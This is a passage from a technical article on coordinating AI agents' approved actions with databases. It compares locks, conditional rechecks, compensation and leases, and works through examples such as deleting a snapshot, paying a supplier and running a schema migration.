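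Unusually, the pages batch 2 has already changed stay changed. On its second attempt, the agent finds its earlier edits and continues from there. In one test, an agent detected from the source labels on a page that it had already added the content. Each page changes completely or not at all, but a batch can remain partly done for a while.

An earlier version used shared locks for reading, and agents lost their locks more often. The wiki agents often edit what they read, so two agents reading the same page soon block each other's edits. This differs from the case of S, where a shared lock during the approval lets the colleague restore data.

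Fission suits a wiki because each edit is useful on its own. It wouldn't suit the disk array purchase, because the approver agreed to the order, the deduction and the closed ticket as a whole.

### Restarting, repairing and undoing

Suppose the agent buys the disk array in separate steps. It takes $50,000 from the team's budget, places the order, and then checks the ticket before closing it. In the meantime, the colleague has withdrawn the request. The budget deduction and the order have already taken effect, so it's too late to simply cancel the action.

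*Restarting* is safe only if repeating the earlier steps does no harm. The CoAgent paper distinguishes changes that overwrite something from changes that add to it. Setting the budget to $50,000 twice has the same result as doing it once, but sending "create an order" twice creates two orders. An agent's program therefore has to check which steps went through before restarting, or use services that detect repeated requests.

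*Repairing* keeps the steps that are still justified and changes the rest, as agent B did with the canary. It saves the most work, but the system has to identify which steps a change affects. It can use recorded links between facts and steps, or rely on the model, with the error rate described above.

*Compensation* is an action that offsets one that has already taken effect. CoAgent's reversals follow the *saga*, an idea Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed in 1987, which splits a long transaction into short ones, each with a compensating transaction. If the third step fails, the program runs the compensation for the second and then for the first. Here, compensation would cancel the order and return the money to the budget.

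Unlike a database rollback, returning the money doesn't erase the effects of the lower balance. Other people could see it in the meantime, and a colleague may have postponed a purchase because of it.

A compensation can also rely on outdated facts. Suppose an agent increases the number of running copies of a service from 3 to 5, and an engineer later raises it to 8 because of heavy traffic. If the agent's program then restores the old value, it cuts the service to 3 copies while traffic is heavy. The reversal should therefore be a conditional write that sets the number to 3 only if it is still 5.

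Others may have built on a change by the time the agent wants to undo it. In some of Khan's sessions, a supervising agent withdrew a plan after another agent had begun to rely on it. Without a record of what depended on the plan, the outcome was wrong in all 120 sessions where this happened. A system that tracked these dependencies and also canceled the dependent work prevented the error in all 120.

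### What nobody can undo

CoAgent lists sending an email and making a payment as actions that cannot be reversed. The sender can follow up with a correction or ask for a refund, but the recipient has read the message, and the payee may refuse to return the money. CoAgent marks such tools as unrecoverable and does not run them until every agent earlier in the order has finished. This keeps those agents from changing the facts afterwards, but people and programs outside the system still can, so the final conditional write is still necessary.

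Some actions can be undone only if someone prepares for it. Nobody can reconstruct a deleted database from the command that deleted it, so CoAgent's tool saves the contents first. Of the 25 tools CoAgent built for the cluster, 12 make changes, and it found a working reversal for all 12. Doing the same for S would mean copying S before deleting it, which saves no storage. The earlier SQL statement is better because it only marks S as deleted. If another program frees the space seven days later, the agent or a person can restore S until then, but S takes up storage for that extra week. Restoring S would not undo the harm to a colleague who needed it during the week and was told that it no longer existed.

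A program may also be unable to tell whether an action took effect, for example if it crashes after sending a payment but before receiving the response. Lyu and colleagues at Huawei state that ATR doesn't solve this problem. The program has to query the payment service before it repeats or compensates for the payment, and if the service can't confirm the outcome, a person has to investigate.

The step that is hardest to undo should come last, as when confirming reservations. This lengthens the gap before that step, so the agent should recheck the approved conditions immediately before it, even if they passed at the start.

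### When the matter goes back to the approver

An agent doesn't need a new approval to retry the same action after a network error if the first attempt had no effect and the approved conditions still hold. It needs a new approval if a condition the approver relied on has become false, or if the agent's fix has changed the action into one they didn't approve.

Whether an agent can correct a value without asking depends on the wording of the approval. In the canary example, if a person had approved "create a canary with the image geo is running", agent B could have corrected the image without asking. If they had approved one particular image after testing it, the correction would be a new action. An approval that names the rule as well as the current value lets the agent make more repairs, but the approver has to trust values they haven't seen.

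Compensation may also need its own approval. Canceling the order for the disk array could incur a fee or upset a supplier, and the approver agreed to neither. The approver can authorize the cancellation in advance, perhaps up to a certain fee. Otherwise the agent should stop and report which steps have taken effect, which of them can still be undone, and until when.

If the agent can't test a condition, for example because the legal department's register is down, ATR blocks any action that depends on authority or can't be undone. Deleting S a few hours late does little harm, and the agent can try the register again before it contacts anyone.

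Each time a request goes back to the approver, a new gap opens in which the conditions can change again. If changes come at a steady average rate and every approval takes 40 minutes, a condition check on S would need an average of 1.07 approvals to get one that passes. A version check that sent the request back after any change would need about eight.

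## Choosing between a lock and a recheck

A lock causes waiting, and a failed recheck causes repeated work. Both can be measured in time, so a designer can estimate them for a given action before building anything.

### A rough cost model

Suppose the agent holds an exclusive lock for a time T, and people and programs that want to change the locked records arrive at an average rate w. About wT of them arrive while the agent holds the lock. Those who come at the start wait for almost all of T and those who come at the end hardly wait, so the average wait is T/2 and the total is

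wT²/2.

A recheck delays nobody else, but it fails if a change that it reacts to falls within the gap. If such changes come at rate r, and K is the cost of replanning and getting a new approval, the expected cost is

(1 − e^(−rT)) × K.

For snapshot S, the table below assumes, as before, that the records behind the preview change 3.1 times an hour and that 0.1 of those changes would make the approval wrong. So w is 3.1, and r is 3.1 for a version check and 0.1 for a condition check. K is 45 minutes, with 5 minutes for replanning and 40 minutes until the approver answers. A designer should replace all of these assumed inputs with figures from the company's own logs.

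| Gap | Lock (total time others wait) | Version check | Condition check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.1 minutes | 4.4 minutes | 0.15 minutes |
| 40 minutes | 41 minutes | 39 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 8 hours | 99 hours | 45 minutes | 25 minutes |

The cost of a lock grows with the square of the gap between approval and action, so a gap 12 times as long makes the lock cost 144 times as much. One failed recheck costs at most K, however long the gap is.

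For short gaps, 1 − e^(−rT) is close to rT. Setting wT²/2 equal to rTK gives T = 2rK/w, which is 2.9 minutes for the condition check. The lock is the better choice for shorter gaps and the condition check for longer ones. Compared with a version check, the lock is better for gaps up to just under 39 minutes, because the version check fails so often.

The break-even point depends on what the lock delays. A lock that blocks only changes that would make the approval wrong, and still lets people add tags, has a w of 0.1. It would be better than the condition check for gaps of up to 84 minutes. If the lock mostly delays nightly scripts, and the designer counts a minute of script time as a tenth of a minute of a person's time, the ordinary lock breaks even at about 28 minutes.

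The table counts only one failure per action. If every new approval brings another gap of the same length, each attempt succeeds with probability e^(−rT), so the expected number of attempts is e^(rT). This gives the earlier figure of about eight approvals for a version check with a 40-minute gap, where the seven or so failures would take more than five hours. With an 8-hour gap, the condition check needs 2.2 attempts on average, and the version check would in practice never succeed.

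### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out deadlock, which can be about as bad as a failed recheck. It also doesn't count people waiting for a program that is itself waiting for the agent.

The model also assumes that the list of conditions is complete. Suppose the list lacks a condition that becomes false once in 100 hours on average, and a wrong deletion takes 20 hours to repair. Over a 40-minute gap, the condition has about a 0.7% chance of becoming false, so the expected harm is about 8 minutes of repair. That is nearly three times the table's figure for the condition check. A version check would catch the change if the change altered the record of S, and a lock would prevent it if the lock covered the right record.

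Writers that ignore the lock don't wait for it, so if half of them ignore it, the formula gives half the waiting time, even though the lock now protects much less.

### Spare capacity

Early database simulations gave conflicting results about whether locking or restarting worked better. In 1987, Agrawal, Carey and Livny showed in *Concurrency Control Performance Modeling* that the studies were based on different assumptions about hardware. They simulated a database in which transactions either waited for locks, restarted as soon as they met a lock, or ran freely until a check at the end.

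With one processor and two disks, locking completed the most transactions per second, because the other methods used scarce disk time on work they later threw away. With 25 processors and 50 disks, checking at the end completed slightly more, because it used disks that would otherwise have been idle. At its best, it kept the disks busy 81% of the time, against 34% for locking, but with both methods only 30% of disk time went into work that was kept.

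Another experiment is closer to an agent's situation. Each transaction read some records, paused as if a person were looking at a form, and then wrote. The computing took about half a second. Locking did better when the pause was one second, but checking at the end did better when it was five or ten seconds, because the longer pauses left the machine with so much idle time.

An agent pauses for minutes or hours, which favors a recheck. But a failed recheck also uses up the approver's attention and the tokens that the provider bills for, and there is usually little of either to spare. If one person handles sixty requests a day, each repeated request delays the others, so K is larger than the 45 minutes assumed above. In Lyu and colleagues' tests of CoAgent, where K was large and conflicts were certain, restarting after a failed final check was slower than letting agents take turns.

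A designer can also make K smaller. The program around the agent can test the conditions every minute during the wait and withdraw the request as soon as one fails, so the approver doesn't read an outdated request. Yang and colleagues suggest allowing a model to be interrupted while it is computing. The final check is still needed with either measure.

Agrawal and colleagues also found that both locking and the check at the end slowed down when too many transactions ran at once. With one processor and two disks, locking performed best with 25 transactions at a time, and the check at the end performed best with 10. This suggests limiting how many agents may work on the same records at once, whichever method the designer chooses.

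### Locks and checks that developers wrote by hand

Programmers often make mistakes with both locks and rechecks. *Many Faces of Ad Hoc Transactions* examined eight popular open-source web applications, including the forum software Discourse, the social network Mastodon and the online shop Spree. It covered 91 places where developers had coordinated database changes in their own code instead of leaving it to the database. Developers used locks in 65 of them and a recheck before writing in the other 26. The researchers found errors in 53 of the 91, and 28 of those had severe consequences, such as charging customers too much. Developers confirmed 33 of the faulty cases.

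The researchers found the cases by searching for words such as "lock" and "concurrency", so the 58% error rate may not hold for all such code. Still, the projects they studied are widely used and have public code, and a company's internal agent tools probably get less scrutiny.

Most of the errors concerned the lock or check itself:

- Mastodon used a lock that expired after a set time, but its code never tested whether the lock had expired before the work was done. Deleted posts showed up in followers' timelines.
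- Some Spree code asked the database for a row lock outside a transaction, so the database released the lock as soon as the statement ended.
- In two cases, developers read a record to find out what to lock, and then forgot to read it again once they had the lock.
- Some hand-written checks left a gap between the check and the write. This happened only where developers had written the check themselves (16 cases). Every check generated by the applications' database libraries was correct.

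Spree also had two sets of code for the same requests, one for web pages and one for other programs. Only the web page code took the locks, so the other code could change the same data at any time.

The errors in the checks are simple to fix by using the conditional write that the database or its library provides. The errors in the locks are harder to prevent, because someone has to find every piece of code that writes the data. This is a reason to prefer a conditional write when the cost model gives similar results for both.

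### Switching from one method to the other

A database can also start a transaction without locks and add them later. *ATCC* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for agents that send a series of SQL queries inside one transaction. The researchers observed a flight-booking agent whose transactions took about 20 seconds, compared with 0.3 milliseconds for ordinary ones. In the early phase, the agent looked at many flights and changed almost nothing. In the last phase, it read 3% of the rows but made over 90% of the writes.

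ATCC works as follows:

1. Each transaction starts without locks, and the database notes the version of everything it reads.
2. A policy trained on past runs estimates which phase the agent is in, how contested its records are and how much work a restart would waste.
3. When the risk gets too high, the database checks that the records to be protected haven't changed and locks them. It often locks only the contested ones.
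4. The transaction keeps these locks until it ends. At the end, the database rechecks the versions of everything it didn't lock.

If two transactions request the same lock, the one with the higher priority gets it. Priority rises with the work a transaction has done, its waiting time and think time, and the number of times it has restarted.

In the flight-booking test, ATCC completed about 2.5 agent transactions per second, twice as many as pure locking and 2.5 times as many as a check at the end. It used an estimated 13,000 tokens per transaction, compared with 33,000 for the check at the end. The paper's headline claim of improvements of up to 10,000 times comes from artificial workloads, in which simulated agents paused for only 1 to 20 milliseconds between operations.

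The flight-booking agent doesn't wait for a person, so its locks last seconds. ATCC also compares versions, and Lyu and colleagues at Huawei point out that such schemes don't determine whether a changed business fact invalidates the reasoning behind an action.

Some databases retry a failed transaction with locks on whatever it used the first time. Zhou and colleagues explain why this simpler approach can fail for agents. When the flight-booking agent retried a task, less than half of its plan stayed the same, so the locks might cover the wrong records. An approval that names the action and its conditions avoids this problem, because the second attempt depends on the same facts.

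### Five questions for the designer

1. *Can the target system test every approved condition as it writes?* If so, the designer can put the conditions into the write and hold no lock during the approval. If another system holds one of the facts, its owner can copy the fact into the target or keep it fixed for the moment of the write. Where one service owns the approval and another owns the resource, *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* proposes deriving a reservation from the approval and using it up in the same step as the write.

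2. *Can the agent stop the action once it has begun?* If it can stop between steps, it can recheck before each one. If it can't, the conditions have to hold until the action is over, as they do for a train that is too close to the points to brake. That requires a lock for as long as the action runs, but not for the approval before it.

3. *Do all writers respect the lock?* The designer can find out by locking a test record and trying to change it in every way that people and programs use, including the web console and administrators' scripts. If any attempt succeeds, the lock still saves some wasted work, but the target system has to check the conditions itself.

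4. *Does the action use up something scarce?* Money, stock and computing quotas call for a reservation, because a recheck can find that someone else has spent the money while the approver was deciding.

5. *Can someone undo the action?* If so, a mistake costs only the repair, and a condition check with a tested reversal is usually enough. If not, the designer should add a check that fails after any change not known to be harmless. It also helps to make the action reversible for a while, as with marking S as deleted.

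*OptiMA* (2025), a framework for systems with many agents, draws a stronger conclusion from the fifth question. When some actions irreversibly affect real objects, it rules out methods that check only at the end, because they abort too many tasks. This is a good argument if an agent takes irreversible steps along the way, but it doesn't apply when the only irreversible step comes last, because a failed check then stops the task before that step.

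### Long work without locks, then a short lock

The answers often lead to a combination in which the agent does the slow work without locks and holds a lock only while it acts:

1. The agent reads the facts, plans the action and waits for the approval without locking anything.
2. Once it has the approval, the program around the agent locks the few records that the conditions depend on, always in the same order to avoid deadlock.
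3. It reads the conditions again from the systems that hold them.
4. If they all hold, it carries out the action. Otherwise it tells the agent which condition failed.
5. It releases the locks once the target system has confirmed the result.

In the model, a two-second lock makes others wait less than two thousandths of a second in total per deletion. The total time for the combination is therefore about the same as for the condition check alone, 2.9 minutes for a 40-minute gap, and the combination also protects conditions that a single conditional write can't cover. ShiftGuard's deletion used this kind of lock to detect a new reference in another table.

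Discourse uses a similar method for editing posts. When a user opens a post, the page contains its version number. When the user saves, Discourse locks the post, compares that number with the current version, writes the new text and releases the lock. Because Discourse holds the lock only during the save, the user can take an hour over the edit without blocking anyone.

In *When AI Agents Commit*, He and Yu (2026) combine locks with a recheck for actions that depend on several systems. In their example, an agent orders goods based on stock levels, a supplier's certificate, the spending policy and a manager's approval. The system records every value the model sees. Before placing the order, it takes its locks, reads the values again, and keeps them fixed until the database has safely stored the order. It must also check whether the issuer has withdrawn the certificate, because withdrawal doesn't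 change the file.

The system has a strict mode, which requires every value the model used to be unchanged, and a looser one, which accepts the order if it is still valid under the current values. These resemble a version check and a condition check. In both modes, the system rejects the order if the current policy requires different authorizations from those recorded with it. The agent also must not treat the order as placed until it has a receipt stored in the same transaction. Otherwise, it might plan its next steps around an order that failed. He and Yu's prototype stopped every error they staged in a suite of 28 test sequences, and it added 3.22 milliseconds on average. They designed the tests themselves, and the result depends on every process that writes relevant data using the system.

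If the recheck keeps failing, the agent can take a lease before it reads the facts again. Suppose S is on a busy system where invalidating changes come 3 times an hour instead of 0.1, in addition to the 3 harmless ones. The lock and the condition check now break even at a gap of about 25 minutes instead of 3. With a 15-minute lease, others would wait about 11 minutes, while a condition check over the same gap would lose about 24 minutes. The approver has to know about the limit and be available. If they don't answer in time, the lease expires and the request goes back in the queue.

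Before taking such a lock, the agent should find out why the earlier attempts failed. At the rate originally assumed, a condition check with a 40-minute gap would fail three times in a row in fewer than 1 in 3,000 actions, so three failures mean that rate was wrong. If the checks failed because colleagues keep restoring data from S, people still need S, and the agent should withdraw the request instead of locking them out.

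### Deleting S

The SQL transaction described earlier covers the restore jobs, the legal holds and the newer backup. The storage system must also check the approver's authority against current data from the permission service. Marking S as deleted takes milliseconds, so there is no long operation to interrupt, and a colleague can still recover S until another program frees the space.

The agent should therefore not hold a lock during the 40 minutes. According to the model, an exclusive lock would make others wait a total of 41 minutes to avoid an average of 2.9 minutes of repeated work.

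If S is stored with a provider whose delete command accepts no conditions, the designer can use the same order of steps that railways use to cancel a route. The program first withdraws everyone else's permission to restore from S. It waits until the change has taken effect everywhere and any request already on its way has arrived, and only then looks for running jobs. If there are none, it deletes S. If it finds one, it gives the permission back.

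### Paying a supplier

Suppose an agent proposes paying an $8,000 invoice. The approval depends on the invoice being unpaid, the amount and bank details being correct, the approver having the authority, and the budget having enough money left. The bank can't check any of this, and the company might not get the money back.

- *Request.* The agent reserves $8,000 of the budget, with an expiry time that the program extends while the request is open. Nothing else needs a hold, so colleagues can still correct the supplier's address.
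- *Recheck.* After the approval, the company's database tests the remaining conditions in one transaction. In the same transaction it changes the invoice from "unpaid" to "paying" and stores an identifier for this payment.
- *Payment.* The program sends the bank the request with that identifier, so that the bank can recognize a repeat and not pay twice.
- *Result.* The program marks the invoice as paid, or releases the money if the bank refuses. If no answer comes, it asks the bank what happened to that identifier. It never sends the payment again under a new one.

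A version check is better than a condition check for the bank details. These details seldom change for harmless reasons, and a change while the request awaits approval could be fraud, so a person should look at it.

The status "paying" acts as a lock on the invoice, so the company needs a rule for payments interrupted by a crash. *Many Faces of Ad Hoc Transactions* describes how a crash during a checkout in Spree could leave a payment with the status "processing". After the restart, Spree treated the payment as still in progress, so it neither resumed it nor started a new one, and the customer could never finish the purchase. To avoid this, the company's database should store when each payment began, and a separate program should check with the bank about any payment that has been "paying" for more than, say, ten minutes.

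### Changing a database's structure

A *migration* changes how a database stores its data. One of ShiftGuard's sixteen operations was a migration that could go ahead only if the record showed that the new structure was compatible, someone had approved the migration, the policy allowed it, the data was intact and nobody had already applied it. Zheng and colleagues kept these facts in a single row, so one conditional write could test them all. On a real system, compatibility depends on which versions of the company's programs are running. Somebody has to update that field whenever a team installs or reverts a program, or the check will use outdated information.

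Real migrations can also take hours. Suppose an agent proposes to store order prices in cents instead of dollars, and copying the data takes eight hours. Some changes of this kind make the database rewrite the whole table and block everyone else in the meantime. With ten orders a second, even a 30-second block delays 300 orders by an average of 15 seconds, or 75 minutes in total. The agent should therefore split the work into steps, most of which it can stop:

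1. It adds an empty column for the new prices, which takes a very short lock.
2. The company's programs start writing each new price to both columns. Meanwhile, the migration program copies the old prices in small batches and rechecks the conditions before each batch. If one fails, it stops, and the only thing left behind is an unused column.
3. When all rows match, it takes a short lock, rechecks everything and raises the structure's version number from 4 to 5. From then on, programs read the new column.
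4. A week later, it removes the old column.

A long lock is the better choice for one resource, the right to migrate a given database. Two migrations of the same database are likely to interfere with each other, so the migration program should lock out other migrations for the whole eight hours it runs. If one other migration comes along per day, its expected wait is 80 minutes. If the program instead checked for other migrations only at the end, it would have a 28% chance of finding one and having to discard eight hours of copying, an average loss of 2.3 hours. The lock is better here because few people want to run migrations and a failure wastes hours of copying. The program should hold the lock as a lease that it keeps renewing, so that a crash doesn't block migrations indefinitely.

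An administrator can still bypass this lock by changing the structure directly. The condition in step 3 must therefore require that the version number is still 4, and the database must raise that number after any change to the structure, including manual ones.

Step 4 is the only one that destroys data. The agent needs new approval for it unless the original approval covers it, and by then a week of logs can show whether any program still reads the old column. The migration program can also rename the column a day before removing it. If a forgotten monthly report still depends on the column, the report fails, and renaming the column back takes a moment.
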